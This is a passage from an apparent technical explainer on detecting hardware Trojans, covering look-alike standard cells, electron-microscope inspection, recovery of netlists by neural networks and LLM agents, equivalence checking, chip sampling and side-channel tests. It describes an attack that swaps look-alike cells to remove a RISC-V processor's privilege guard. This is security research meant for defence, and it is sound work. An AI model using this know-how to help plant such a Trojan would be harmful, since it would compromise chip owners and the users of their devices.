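Most of the identical pairs are logical opposites, which is why the paper calls them "invisible inversions". An XNOR gate always outputs the opposite of an XOR gate, and an inverter outputs the opposite of a buffer, which passes its input on unchanged. The identical pair at 40 nanometres is a cell that supplies a constant 1 and a cell that supplies a constant 0.

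The last row of the table adds up the paper's counts for each cell type. It shows that the number of pairs in a library is a poor guide to the number of openings on a particular chip. The 90-nanometre and 40-nanometre libraries each have one identical pair, but an attacker could choose among thousands of XOR and XNOR gates on the 90-nanometre chip and among 31 cells that only supply constants on the 40-nanometre chip. The 65-nanometre library has no identical pair, but its two closest pairs score 0.97.

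### How often a swap would go unnoticed

A similarity score compares averages, but an inspector has to judge individual cells, so Dorschel and colleagues also changed the rule for raising an alarm. The 2023 method flagged a cell if it fitted its own label badly, and the analyst had to choose a threshold for each chip. The new method flags a cell if another cell type fits it better than its label does. A stray bright spot makes the cell fit every type slightly worse, so it rarely causes an alarm.

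They tested the rule on the ten most similar pairs in each library by pretending that every cell of one type was a disguised cell of the other. At 90 nanometres, the new method missed almost no swaps except in the one identical pair, while template matching failed on nearly all ten pairs. At 28 nanometres, the new method missed a large share of swaps in the five identical pairs but did much better on the other five. On the 65-nanometre chip, it missed about a fifth of swaps or fewer in eight pairs and about half in the other two.

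The researchers also reran the original contest for the replaced cells:

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by the 2023 method | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Found by via positions | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| False alarms, 2023 method | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| False alarms, via positions | 30 | over 5,000 | 16 | 91 |

The new method found the three cells that the blue team had missed in the same pictures. The 2023 software had missed them because it used a cruder comparison, with the first example of each cell type as the template for all the others. Since the pictures were the same, neither the microscope nor the cell library had been the obstacle for these three cells.

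The paper's text reports that the method raised fewer false alarms on three of the four chips, but its table shows fewer on only two. On the 40-nanometre chip, false alarms rose from 11 to 16. The method did badly on the 65-nanometre chip because the pictures contain bright artefacts that the program misidentifies as vias. Template matching works better on that chip because it also uses the grey trenches, and the researchers recommend running both methods.

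### A processor with its guard removed

Dorschel and colleagues showed what an attacker could do with look-alike cells, using Ibex, an open-source RISC-V processor. They prepared complete layouts of it in the 65- and 28-nanometre libraries, then replaced a handful of cells with their opposites. The altered processor treats every program as having the highest privileges, so any application could read encryption keys from protected memory or bypass the device's startup checks.

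Nobody manufactured these chips, so the claim that inspectors would miss the change rests on the published photographs, which include nearly all the cells the processor uses. Photographs of the wiring would be unlikely to help, because the change did not require moving any wires.

The researchers acknowledge that the Trojan is always on, so a short test of whether the processor still refuses forbidden requests would easily expose it. A hidden trigger could keep it inactive during such a test, but adding one would take many more swapped cells, and an attacker might run out of useful places where a swap doesn't show in photographs. The demonstration is strongest as evidence against relying on photographs alone.

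### What better pictures would fix

Cleaner samples and sharper pictures would remove much of the dust, the noise at 28 nanometres and the bright artefacts at 65 nanometres. This should reduce false alarms and save analysts time. It would also help with pairs that are similar but not identical, such as the sixth to tenth closest pairs at 28 nanometres, which score 0.99, even though the tenth pair differs by one via.

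Sharper pictures of the same features can't distinguish two cells whose vias are in the same places. Dorschel and colleagues considered photographing the lowest metal layer from the front instead. That might distinguish some similar pairs, but they expect little or no visible difference between the identical-looking XOR and XNOR gates at 90 nanometres. Microscopy that shows doping, the impurities that set how silicon conducts, could distinguish some of the pairs, but imaging a whole chip this way would be expensive and difficult.

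They predict that the problem will get worse in newer processes, because tighter packing forces cells into more regular patterns. The rise in average similarity from 0.37 to 0.50 fits that explanation, but it comes from one 28-nanometre library. They also cite a study of a 55-nanometre library that found many look-alike cells but no indistinguishable patterns. Four libraries are enough to show that look-alikes are common, but not to establish a trend or predict how similar the cells in a 3-nanometre library would be.

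### Designing without look-alikes

The proposed defence is to exclude both cells of each identical pair from the design. Synthesis programs already accept a list of cells to avoid, and most logic functions can be built from other cells. For the 28-nanometre library, the list covers nine cell types in eight variants each, or 72 entries. When Dorschel and colleagues applied it to their processor, the area grew by 0.013 percent, the delay by 0.047 percent and the power by 0.022 percent.

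This works even though the attacker can still take the forbidden cells from the foundry's library, because a swap is invisible only if the new cell looks like the one it replaces. If the design has no XOR gate of that type, the attacker cannot replace one with the matching XNOR, and putting the XNOR in place of a different cell changes the pattern of vias.

Designers can find the look-alike cells without photographing anything if the foundry gives them the positions of the vias inside each cell, and they need to do this only once per library. Foundries could prevent the problem by giving every cell type a different via pattern. For an organisation about to order a sensitive chip, there is good evidence for excluding the look-alikes, and doing so costs very little. Nearly identical pairs would remain, and designers could exclude some of those too, at a somewhat higher cost.

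It doesn't help with a chip that already exists. The owner of the 28-nanometre chip in the experiment could report that no cell visibly differs from the layout, but would have to add that about 9,600 cells could have been swapped for their opposites without any visible change in the pictures.

### What machine learning has added

After the 2023 study, the Bochum researchers said that machine learning could probably find the changes they had missed, but a method without a neural network found them first. Machine learning has contributed more to an earlier step, turning noisy photographs into clean drawings.

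*EVHA* (2022) proposed a computer-vision system to find added, deleted and changed cells in SEM pictures. *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026) describes a later system, SEM2GDS, which uses neural networks in two stages to convert such pictures into a layout file. Software can then compare this file with the original layout shape by shape, which is most useful when the inspector wants to check wires or the shapes inside cells as well as where each cell is.

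The most recent example is a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. In *DEEP-LENS*, Maitra, Chakraborty and Mukhopadhyay (2026) took a microprocessor from a connected household-type device, stripped it to the transistors with acid and made 1,296 pictures of it. They trained the model to turn a dirty photograph into a clean layout, using 80 percent of the pictures and the correct drawings for them. On the remaining pictures, the area shared by the model's shapes and the correct ones was about 91 percent of the total area the two covered. The model detected more than 91 percent of modified shapes.

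That is no better than the 37 of 40 from 2023, although the tasks differ too much for a real comparison. The pictures covered only a square 156 micrometres on a side, about 0.2 percent of the chip. The model was trained and tested on neighbouring patches of that one chip, so the result doesn't show how well it would do on a chip from another laboratory.

Unlike template matching, a generative model risks removing real changes, because it fills in what is likely given the layouts in its training data. It may treat a small added shape in a noisy picture as debris and remove it, and the drawing will then match the layout. Anyone who uses such a model should keep the original photograph and measure how often the model removes real changes.

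A shortage of data holds the field back more than the choice of network does. Deep learning needs large numbers of labelled pictures, and chip companies are reluctant to publish photographs of their designs. One proposed solution is federated learning, in which each organisation trains on its own pictures and shares only updates to a common model. Existing models also transfer poorly to new data. Karadağ and colleagues note that neural networks for removing noise need retraining for every new dataset. They also tested all 30 sets of software and data released with the 187 papers in their survey, and could reproduce the key results of only seven. Their survey left out papers specifically about Trojans, but these rely on the same image processing. The Bochum dataset is therefore useful for much more than its 40 changes, because later researchers can test new methods on the same chips.

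### Clearing the false alarms

The computation produces a list of suspect cells, perhaps several hundred long. If nobody has tampered with the chip, all of them are false alarms. emsec's software can show the suspects one at a time, with the picture of each cell next to its processed versions. The analyst presses one key to dismiss a suspect and another to save a view of the whole tile with the cell highlighted. At half a minute each, the 360 false alarms on the 28-nanometre chip would take three hours to review. The 5,000 or more that the via method produced at 65 nanometres would take about a working week, which is a good reason to use template matching on that chip.

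The order of the list matters when time is short. Dorschel and colleagues sort cells by a margin:

margin = (similarity to the cell's label) − (similarity to the best alternative)

Suppose 15 of 16 via positions fit the label and 12 of 16 fit the nearest alternative. The margin is 0.94 − 0.75 = 0.19, so the label is probably right. A negative margin means that another cell type fits better. An analyst who checks the lowest margins first will miss the fewest swaps in the hours available. Pairs of cell types that look identical have a margin of about zero, and further study of the images won't distinguish them, so they belong on a separate list for electrical testing or a different kind of microscopy.

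The analyst should check some cells whatever their margin. A cell with only a few vias can match the wrong pattern by chance. Rare cell types are also a problem, because the representative depends on a majority of examples. One buffer type on the 28-nanometre chip occurs only once. If an attacker had replaced that buffer, the replacement would have served as its own template, so the analyst has to compare such a cell with the library's drawing.

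If an analyst dismisses a suspect cell because a speck of dust covers it, the cell remains unchecked. The simplest remedy is to photograph the same place on a second chip from the same lot. Any dust on that chip will almost certainly be somewhere else, whereas a change that the foundry made in the masks would appear on both chips.

Suspects that remain after these checks need an explanation. The software can compare the picture with a library of templates and identify the cell type that fits best. An engineer can then use the netlist to work out what the circuit would do with that cell in place.

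An analyst who has dismissed 300 specks of dust in a row may well dismiss the one real swap too. Moos's trick can test for this and takes little effort. Before the review, a colleague can change a few dozen labels in a copy of the layout file and keep the list secret. If the analyst finds nearly all of them, the verdict on the remaining cells deserves some confidence, provided the colleague's swaps were as subtle as an attacker's would be.

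## Recovering the circuit from images and comparing its logic

Matching cells against a layout doesn't check the wires, and an owner who has only the netlist or the RTL has no layout to match against. In both cases, somebody also has to photograph the metal layers and work out what connects to what.

If the owner has the layout file, software can compare each photographed layer with the same layer in the file. NDIA considers this the straightforward option for defensive work because nobody has to reconstruct the circuit. Without a layout, the analyst has to turn the photographs into a netlist and compare its logic with the reference.

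### A whole processor from photographs

The MOS 6502, an 8-bit processor from 1975 that powered the Apple II, is a small-scale example of the procedure. In 2009, Greg James, Barry Silverman and Brian Silverman of the Visual6502 project opened a 6502 and photographed its surface through an optical microscope. They then stripped the chip and photographed the silicon underneath.

They outlined every component in the aligned photographs, about 20,000 shapes. The overlaps between these shapes determine the circuit. For example, a line of polysilicon (a conducting form of silicon) forms a transistor wherever it crosses a doped strip of the chip's surface. Software computed the overlaps and produced a netlist of 3,510 transistors, not counting those that act only as resistors. A simulation of this netlist runs original 6502 programs, including Atari games.

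Running old programs is a weaker check than proving equivalence with the designers' netlist, but a hidden counter would still be among those transistors, where an analyst could find it.

The 6502 has one layer of metal, and its features are several thousandths of a millimetre wide, so ordinary light can resolve them. A modern chip has a dozen or more metal layers and features far smaller than the wavelength of light. It also has too many shapes to draw by hand. At the 6502's rate of nearly six shapes per transistor, a million cells of eight transistors each would need about 45 million shapes, which would take one person seven years at one shape every five seconds, day and night.

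### Tracing the wires

On a modern chip, the analyst photographs each metal layer with an electron microscope before removing it to expose the next. In the process Karadağ and colleagues describe, software stitches the pictures of each layer together, then stacks the layers by warping them until anchor points in neighbouring layers line up. Next, it marks each pixel as metal or background, a step called segmentation. A continuous patch of metal is a wire, and a via joins it to a wire on the layer above or below.

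In the chip's bottom layers, template matching identifies the cells, and the vias show which wire connects to which input or output. If the analyst doesn't know the cell library, software can look for patterns that repeat across the chip. The analyst then has to work out each pattern's function from its transistors, but only once per cell type. The result is a netlist without names.

A segmentation that looks almost perfect can still produce the wrong circuit if a bridge a few pixels wide joins two wires that should be separate. Wilson, Asadizanjani and colleagues (2020), in *Histogram-based Auto Segmentation*, warned that one such merger among the transistors' polysilicon shapes could change the function of the entire recovered circuit. They preferred an algorithm that errs towards splitting shapes.

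*SAMSEM* (Gehrmann, Ricker and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts electrical mistakes: broken wires, short circuits, missing wires and wires that don't exist. Its program labels 97.2 percent of pixels correctly and U-Net, an older type of neural network, labels 96.6 percent correctly, but U-Net makes six times as many electrical mistakes.

SAMSEM is Meta's Segment Anything Model 2, a general image model, retrained on photographs of real chips. The original model shrinks every picture to 1,024 pixels on a side. Microscope pictures can be ten times that size, so the gaps between fine wires disappear. Cutting the picture into small patches preserves the gaps, but the model then detects nonexistent wires in patches that are all metal or all background. SAMSEM processes each picture both ways and keeps the better result for each patch. If both results look noisy, it flags the patch for a person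 to check.

The pictures came from 14 chips with features from about 200 down to 20 nanometres. After training on seven of the chips, SAMSEM made 0.72 mistakes per hundred wires on new pictures of those seven. On the other seven it made 5.53, while the best earlier method made about 22. Some of these mistakes came from damaged samples and some from unreliable labels, because the people who labelled the pictures couldn't always tell whether two wires touched.

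An owner whose chip is unfamiliar to the model should expect an error rate closer to the higher figure, unless somebody first labels part of the chip by hand and retrains the model. The error rate on unfamiliar chips was still falling as the researchers added chips to the training set, so a larger set would probably reduce it further.

### Finding registers and adders among unnamed gates

A recovered netlist contains thousands or millions of gates, with no indication of what they are for. Grouping the gates into registers, adders and state machines (circuits that step through a fixed set of states) makes it easier to match them with the reference and to understand any logic the reference doesn't explain.

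Much of the automatic work on this goes back to 2013, when Subramanyan, Tsiskaridze and colleagues, in *Reverse Engineering Digital Circuits Using Functional Analysis*, published a set of algorithms that needed no human help. For each gate, their tool lists the small sets of signals, up to six at a time, that fully determine the gate's output. It then works out the function and looks it up in a library. An adder, for instance, needs a carry circuit at each bit, which is on when at least two of three inputs are on:

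carry = ab + bc + ca

Here ab means "a and b", and the plus sign means "or". If the tool finds a chain of these circuits, each feeding its output to the next, it has probably found an adder.

The tool finds counters by looking for registers in which each bit depends on all the lower bits. A SAT solver then confirms that each bit flips only when all the lower bits are 1 (or all 0, if the counter counts down). This method would probably find the hidden counter in the circuit for F, but an analyst would still have to notice that the counter is undocumented.

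The algorithms did best on regular arithmetic and worst on irregular control logic. They identified 93 percent of the gates in a 16-bit processor, but only 51 percent in a voting machine controller. This weakness matters for Trojan detection, because a trigger can easily resemble irregular control logic.

Later researchers trained graph neural networks, which treat gates as points and wires as links between them, to predict what kind of module each gate belongs to. Karadağ and colleagues object that the tests of many such methods were too easy. GNN-RE, one of the best-known networks, was evaluated on netlists in which synthesis had not merged logic across module boundaries. Several methods for finding state machines assume that the control registers form their own small loop, but in real designs the control logic and the data often belong to one enormous loop.

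### Language models that read circuits

Language models can also rewrite a netlist as readable RTL. *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu, 2026) presents a system called LOCA that does this. LOCA cuts the netlist into *cones*, each containing all the logic that determines the next values of a group of related registers. A separate AI agent rewrites each cone, and a formal tool either proves that the rewrite is equivalent or returns a counterexample. If the tool returns a counterexample, the agent has two more tries. If every attempt fails, LOCA keeps the original gates, so the result never includes an incorrect rewrite.

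An exact copy of the netlist would also pass the proof, so the researchers count a recovery as successful only if it removes more than 60 percent of the basic logic operators. LOCA succeeded in 74 percent of runs, compared with 5 percent when a model received the whole netlist at once. The median cost with a cheap model was under a dollar. Splitting the netlist in other ways didn't work, even when the pieces were about the same size.

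Claude Sonnet 5.5 recovered a public serial controller from its whole netlist in four of five attempts. As a control, the researchers then changed the controller's behavior in four places, and all five attempts on the changed version produced little more than copies of the gates. The model had apparently remembered the public design. An inspector who asked it to describe a tampered copy of a well-known chip might therefore get a description of the original. LOCA's proof would catch that error in recovered RTL, because RTL that omitted the Trojan's logic would not be equivalent to the netlist, but it would not check a plain-English explanation.

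In *RTLREX*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply a similar division of labor to circuits without memory. In one case, the language model could not determine whether a circuit treated an intermediate sum as a signed number. It requested tests around a likely boundary, which showed that a sum of 511 contributed 511 but a sum of 512 contributed −512, so the sum was a signed 10-bit number. The researchers also point out that WolFEx, an earlier tool, reported success if its checker ran out of time without finding a difference. RTLREX records such cases as unknown, and an inspector should do the same.

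*HWRE-Bench* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a layout file with all the internal names removed. Without being asked, GPT-6.1-sol wrote a program to trace the metal and vias into a netlist. In a separate case, Claude Opus 5.5 took less than ten minutes to recover a working model of a small AI accelerator circuit of about 1,900 gates. The recovered model matched the original on every output for more than 250,000 simulated clock ticks.

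In the main test, an audit, the agent received a specification and a circuit with eight planted defects, and had to write tests that would accept the correct design and reject every defective one. Most failed attempts missed a defect, and few rejected the correct design. Under one version of the instructions, a third of the agent's actions involved analysing the netlist. Under another, which described the circuit as a black box, only 2 percent did, but the pass rate was about the same. An agent can evidently pass an audit with little analysis of the netlist, but this approach would miss a Trojan with a rare trigger. Commercial safety filters also stopped 7 of GPT-6.1-sol's 44 audit runs.

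| Method | Starting point | Largest circuit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms of 2013 | Netlists from synthesis software | 14,291 gates | 78% of gates identified across eight designs |
| LOCA | Netlists from synthesis software | 4,909 gates; 20,794 with an earlier version | Largest recovered in 1 of 4 runs; 1 of 2 with the earlier version |
| RTLREX | Netlists of circuits without memory | 30 benchmark circuits | Equivalent RTL for all 30 |
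| GPT-6.1-sol in HWRE-Bench | Layout file | 2,072 cells | Passed the audit in 2 of 4 valid runs |

The 2013 approach has also worked on a much larger design. *Reverse Engineering Digital Circuits Using Structural and Functional Analyses* reports identifying 68 percent of a system-on-chip with more than 375,000 logic elements.

None of the methods in the table started from photographs. Nearly all netlist algorithms assume an error-free netlist, according to Karadağ and colleagues, but netlists recovered from real images contain errors.

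### How many mistakes to expect

If software identifies a million cells with 99.99 percent accuracy, it will misidentify about 100 of them, and each error could look like sabotage. The chance of a perfect netlist is 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times, or roughly 1 in 10^43. The accuracy would have to exceed 99.9999 percent for the expected number of errors to fall below one.

The Bochum experiment achieved an accuracy of about 99.99 percent, with 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells. But that team knew from the layout which cell to expect in each place, and identifying a cell without this information is harder.

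Wires are a bigger problem. A million cells need roughly a million connections, many of which consist of several pieces of metal on different layers. Even if each connection were a single piece, SAMSEM's error rates would imply about 7,200 mistakes on a familiar chip and 55,000 on an unfamiliar one.

Many of these mistakes break rules that every working netlist obeys, so a program can search for them without any reference. A broken wire usually leaves some gate's input connected to nothing, and a short circuit often joins the outputs of two gates. Breaks and short circuits made up 84 percent of SAMSEM's mistakes on unfamiliar chips. In Zhou and colleagues' accelerator case, Claude Opus 5.5 found wires that nothing was driving, traced them to a metal layer its program had skipped, and fixed the error. If the software swaps two wires, however, every input still has a source, so only a comparison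 of the logic can expose the mistake.

Photographing a second chip also helps. If mistakes on the two chips were independent, the two lists of a million cells would disagree in about 200 places. They would both be wrong in the same place about 0.01 times on average, so the analyst could review the disagreements and trust the rest. But the software will misidentify similar-looking cell types in the same way on both chips, so the actual number of shared mistakes is higher.

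### From a counterexample to a place on the chip

An equivalence checker can now compare the corrected netlist with the reference. It first has to pair their registers, which have no names in the recovered netlist. One way is to simulate both circuits with the same inputs and pair the registers that always hold the same values. Zhou and colleagues found that this still worked for nearly all register bits after synthesis software had restructured a netlist three times, but their netlists had no recovery errors. In a recovered netlist, one wrong cell can corrupt the values in many registers during simulation, so the analyst may have to pair some of them by their connections.

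The checker then compares the logic in front of each register separately. Wherever the comparison succeeds, nobody has to look at the photographs of that logic again, which greatly reduces the work. A Trojan there could escape detection only if a mistake in reading the images, such as missing the wires to an added gate, happened to make the recovered logic match the original function.

Where the comparison fails, the counterexample helps to locate the fault. Take the two-NAND version of F again, and suppose the recovered netlist has an AND gate in place of the first NAND. With A, B, C and D all off, simulating both circuits gives:

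| Signal | Reference | Recovered netlist |
|---|---|---|
| First gate (inputs A and B) | 1 | 0 |
| Second gate (inputs C and D) | 1 | 1 |
| Output | 1 | 0 |

The first gate receives the same inputs in both circuits but gives different outputs, so the fault must be in that gate. The extraction software recorded where on the chip it found each cell, so the analyst can go straight to the photograph that shows it.

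If the photograph is unclear, the analyst needs a new one. The transistors may still be available to photograph, but the analyst has removed the metal layers to reach the layers below, so checking a doubtful wire requires a second chip from the same lot. If the new picture shows a NAND gate, the software misread the first picture, and the analyst corrects the netlist and runs the checker again. If it clearly shows an AND gate, the chip differs from the reference.

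Locating a difference between the chip and its design is easiest when the reference is the final netlist, because its gates should correspond one to one with those on the chip. RTL has no gates to compare, so a counterexample narrows the search only to the logic that feeds one register, which could be hundreds of gates. The engineer also has to disable any test circuitry in the comparison and examine it separately.

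### Why look-alike cells defeat this step too

The checker compares whatever functions the image software assigned to the cells. If an XOR gate and an XNOR gate look identical, the software may assign the wrong function, and a proof based on that assignment can't establish which gate is on the chip.

The 28-nanometre chip from Bochum has about 9,600 cells that could each be either of two types that look identical in the photographs. The photographs are therefore consistent with 2^9,600 different netlists. One of these is the designers' netlist, even if someone has swapped a cell for its look-alike. The owner can always find a reading that passes the equivalence check, so passing is not evidence that these cells are genuine.

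Choosing the most sensible interpretation of the circuit doesn't reliably help either. Efe and colleagues gave each cell type in a 43-gate circuit a false label, so that an analyst would have to guess the functions. Random simulation still left 379 possible assignments of functions to cell types. LOCA produced slightly more compact RTL from the true assignment than from the eight alternatives they tried, but the difference was about as large as the variation between repeated runs.

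### What funded programmes have attempted

The US military's research agency, DARPA, tried to make this kind of inspection measurable. According to DARPA's *trusted integrated circuits*, its TRUST programme had three one-year phases, and each successive phase required contractors to examine more transistors in less time. DARPA scored contractors on how likely they were to detect a change and how often they raised a false alarm. Any change to the chip counted, not just Trojans.

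NDIA's 2017 white paper estimates that checking a chip layer by layer costs between $100,000 and $500,000. For a 14-nanometre chip measuring 5 by 5 millimetres, the estimate is about $200,000, or $8,000 per square millimetre. Reconstructing a 14-nanometre design typically took about five samples, though one had sometimes been enough. These sample counts come from the president of MicroNet Solutions, a company that works on the technique, not from a published test.

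IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, aimed in its RAVEN programme to image and reconstruct every layer of a 10-nanometre chip, one square centimetre in area, within 25 days. At the speed of the Bochum experiment, one microscope would need 50 to 208 days to photograph a single layer of that area.

Public research is well short of this goal. Karadağ and colleagues could identify the manufacturing process in 40 papers on recovering circuits from chips, and only four of those dealt with chips at 22 nanometres or below. None covered the newest type of transistor, which manufacturers introduced around 2022. Reimann and colleagues call for fully automatic, error-free recovery as the basis for equivalence checks on finished chips, and say that it "still remains elusive". Secret laboratories may be further ahead, but Karadağ and colleagues note that contractors keep their tools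 and data proprietary, so even a government agency ultimately has to take their results on trust.

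## Testing the chips that will be put to use

Electron microscope inspection destroys the chip, so an owner who orders 10,000 chips can examine only a few in detail and can't use those afterwards. Salmani, Yasin and colleagues point out in *Countering IP Security threats in Supply chain* that inspecting these chips can't establish that the untested ones are free of Trojans. How well the result applies to the rest depends mainly on how many of them an attacker altered.

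### How many chips to destroy

If an attacker altered a mask, the change appears in every chip made from the altered pattern, so dissecting one of those chips can be enough to find it. Because a mask often holds several copies of a small chip side by side, and an attacker might alter only one copy, inspectors should take a chip from each position.

If the attacker altered only some of the chips, the inspectors need luck. Suppose a fraction p of a large lot is altered, and inspectors pick n chips at random. The chance that they pick at least one altered chip is

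1 − (1 − p)^n

| Altered chips | Chips to destroy for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|
| All | 1 |
| 10% of a large lot | 29 |
| 1% of a large lot | 299 |
| 0.1% of a large lot | 2,995 |
| One chip in a lot of 10,000 | 9,500 |

NDIA estimates that a layer-by-layer check of a 14-nanometre chip costs $200,000, so checking 299 chips would cost about $60 million. Checking only the cells, from the back of the chip, is much cheaper. At the speed of the Bochum experiment, one microscope would still take about 15 months to image 299 copies of the 28-nanometre chip used there.

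Most owners will destroy far fewer chips than that. If ten chips from a large lot turn out clean, the owner can be 95 percent confident only that no more than about 26 percent of the lot is altered. If somebody swapped one chip in a lot of 10,000, dissecting ten gives a one in a thousand chance of finding it.

The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise every altered chip they inspect. If they recognise one only half the time, they need about 600 chips instead of 299. Inspecting more chips doesn't help against a swap between two look-alike cells, because the swap is equally invisible on every copy.

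The foundry must not choose which chips are inspected. Flashbots outlines a scheme in which the seller lists every chip in a public register, a random draw assigns chips to inspectors, and another draw decides which buyer gets each chip that passes. An attacker targeting a particular buyer therefore can't know which chip to alter. Some of the chips that pass go to a second inspector, and the organisers can include chips that should fail, to catch inspectors who skip the checks.

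That scheme requires tests that leave the chip working. A destructive inspection leaves nothing for a second inspector to examine. No one can then prove which chip the pictures show, so a dishonest inspector could frame a manufacturer with pictures of a different chip.

Inspectors can measure a chip before dissecting it and, if it proves clean, use those measurements as the golden reference for the rest of the lot. The usefulness of this comparison depends on how small a difference each kind of measurement can reveal.

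### Deriving tests from the specification

The simplest non-destructive test is to run the chip and check its outputs. The expected outputs come from a reference model or from the assertions engineers wrote for the design, but choosing the inputs is harder.

One method uses a model checker backwards. Mishra, in *Verification of Hardware IP Security and Trust*, gives the example of a processor whose decode unit, the part that interprets instructions, should sometimes pause. To find a test that makes it pause, an engineer asserts that it never does. The model checker disproves this with a counterexample, which is a short program:

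1. Do nothing.
2. Add registers 1 and 2, and put the result in register 3.
3. Subtract register 2 from register 3.

The third instruction needs a result that the second hasn't delivered yet, so the decode unit has to wait. The engineer can run this program on the manufactured chip to check whether the chip behaves as specified.

Model checking is slow on complex designs, and sometimes it finds no test. In **concolic testing**, a program instead simulates the design on an ordinary input and records which way each "if" in the source code went. It then uses a solver to find an input that would reverse one of those decisions. Simulating that input takes the design down a new path, and the program repeats the process until it reaches its target.

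Both methods work well for a Trojan already in the RTL, because its trigger is one of the branches the tool can target. A trigger the foundry added isn't in the source code, so no branch leads to it, and the tester can only hit it by chance.

### Why rare triggers escape

At a billion tries a second, testing every possible value of a 32-bit trigger takes about four seconds, but testing every 64-bit value would take almost 600 years. Random inputs take longer because some repeat. Making as many random tries as there are values gives only a 63 percent chance of hitting a particular one, and a 95 percent chance takes three times as many tries. A trigger that waits for two particular 32-bit values in a row is as hard to hit as one 64-bit value, so an attacker doesn't need a 64-bit input.

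Testers can't check for every possible Trojan one by one. In Mishra's example, a small arithmetic circuit with 451 internal signals, there are about 100 billion possible Trojans whose triggers each depend on four signals.

Some triggers are more common. *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (2025) includes one that fires on any byte whose bits read the same backwards as forwards. One in 16 random bytes does this, so a hundred random bytes would almost certainly set it off. The payload stops a counter of received bits from resetting, which corrupts later transfers. A tester who sent a few hand-picked bytes, or checked each byte separately, could easily miss the Trojan.

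Attackers tend to build triggers from rare events, so testers can try to cause those events deliberately. *COVERT* (2026) uses language models to do this on processors bought off the shelf, for which the buyer has no design files or trusted copy. The researchers first identified rare internal events in an open-source processor, mor1kx Cappuccino, and the language models wrote test programs to provoke them. The researchers then applied what they had learned to two other processors, which stood in for the bought ones. The programs achieved more than 80 percent trigger coverage for the rarest 5 percent of events.

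This is useful because people find such programs tedious to write, and a buyer can run them on every chip. The 80 percent figure isn't the chance of finding a Trojan, though, because a trigger may need three or four rare events at the same tick, and a set of programs that provokes each one separately may never combine them. The payload also has to change something that the tester checks, and a Trojan that only leaks a key through the power supply won't change the chip's answers.

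### Power and timing fingerprints

The transistors in a Trojan leak a little current and slow down the wires they are attached to, even if the Trojan never fires. Side-channel measurements can detect these effects without setting off the trigger, which Salmani and colleagues consider the main advantage of such measurements over functional tests.

Testers measure the current a chip draws, its electromagnetic emissions, or the time a signal takes to cross a path. To measure a delay, a tester sends a signal into the path and shortens the clock period until the signal arrives too late. A gate attached to the path slows the signal, so it starts arriving too late at a longer clock period. The set of measurements is the chip's **fingerprint**, which the tester compares with the fingerprint of a trusted chip or with a model's predictions.

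Genuine chips also differ from one another, because tiny variations in manufacturing make some transistors faster or leakier than others. The effect can be far larger than that of a Trojan. Suppose a chip has a million gates, a Trojan adds 100, and the leakage of genuine chips varies by 5 percent. The Trojan adds about 0.01 percent to the leakage, which is 1/500 of the ordinary variation. A more sensitive ammeter wouldn't help. Comparing the chip with a trusted one wouldn't help either, because the trusted chip has variations of its own. *Variability aware Golden Reference Free methodology for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2022) also describes this limitation of trusted chips.

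Engineers can compare parts of a chip with each other, a method called self-referencing. Two identical processor cores on the same piece of silicon, for instance, were manufactured together, so an unexplained difference between them is more suspicious than a difference between two chips. The comparison can't detect a Trojan that the attacker put in both cores.

Another approach is to keep most of the chip inactive. Mishra and colleagues developed a method called MERS, which generates inputs that make rarely active signals switch many times. Adding such inputs also increases switching in the rest of the chip, so the method reorders them to reduce it. In the example above, if only 10,000 gates switch, including the Trojan's 100, the Trojan accounts for 1 percent of the activity instead of 0.01 percent.

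Mishra regards functional tests and side-channel measurements as complementary. Functional tests are largely immune to manufacturing variation and work on tiny Trojans, but good inputs are hard to find. Inputs for side-channel measurements are easy to generate, but the measurements work better on large Trojans than on tiny ones.

Machine learning can help correct for manufacturing variation. In *LASCA*, a neural network learns during testing how far a chip's manufacturing process has drifted from the designers' timing model. The tester can then look for paths that are slow even after allowing for the drift. The method detected close to 90 percent of Trojans in selected benchmark circuits.

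A benchmark is an easier test than a delivered chip. In *Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts* (2021), researchers added a Trojan to a finished layout, had the chip manufactured and measured power and leakage on 25 samples. The Trojan uses ring oscillators, loops of gates that switch continuously, to turn the chip's current up and down in steps. The steps didn't overlap, so an attacker could read them reliably. An inspector with the same equipment could see them too, but only by measuring while the oscillators were on. The researchers judged success by how well the attack worked, so the experiment gives little evidence of how often inspectors would catch it. The Bochum team's microscope inspection, which found 37 of 40 changes, is still a better guide to what inspectors can do with real silicon.

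### Infrared light through the back

The infrared method that revealed the Baochip-1x's memory blocks works because silicon becomes transparent at about 1,000 to 1,100 nanometres, where ordinary camera sensors can still barely detect light. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, used this method to photograph chips already soldered to a circuit board. He removed the infrared filter from a digital camera, lit the back of the chip with two 1,070-nanometre LEDs and recorded the reflection from the lowest layer of metal. The sensor receives roughly a hundredth of the usual signal, so an exposure takes several seconds.

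The owner can test the actual chip that will go into service, after everyone in the supply chain has finished handling it. A chip sent to a laboratory for testing could be swapped on the way back.

In one of Huang's pictures, each pixel covers about 1.7 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). A typical logic gate on a 28-nanometre chip is only about 0.8 micrometres tall, so the picture shows blocks of memory and regions of logic but not individual gates. Bunniestudios' *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates* describes a machine he had built by 2024 that scans a whole chip automatically, taking seconds per square millimetre. He thinks the machine has a reasonable chance of counting every gate on a 130-nanometre chip. On a 22-nanometre chip, it can limit the amount of extra logic to "a couple dozen" flip-flops, the cells that store a register's bits.

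A couple of dozen flip-flops, at roughly 20 to 30 transistors each, contain some 500 to 700 transistors. A trigger that compares a 64-bit value with a constant needs over 400. An attacker could therefore just about fit such a trigger within the uncertainty on a 22-nanometre chip, but would have little room left for a payload.

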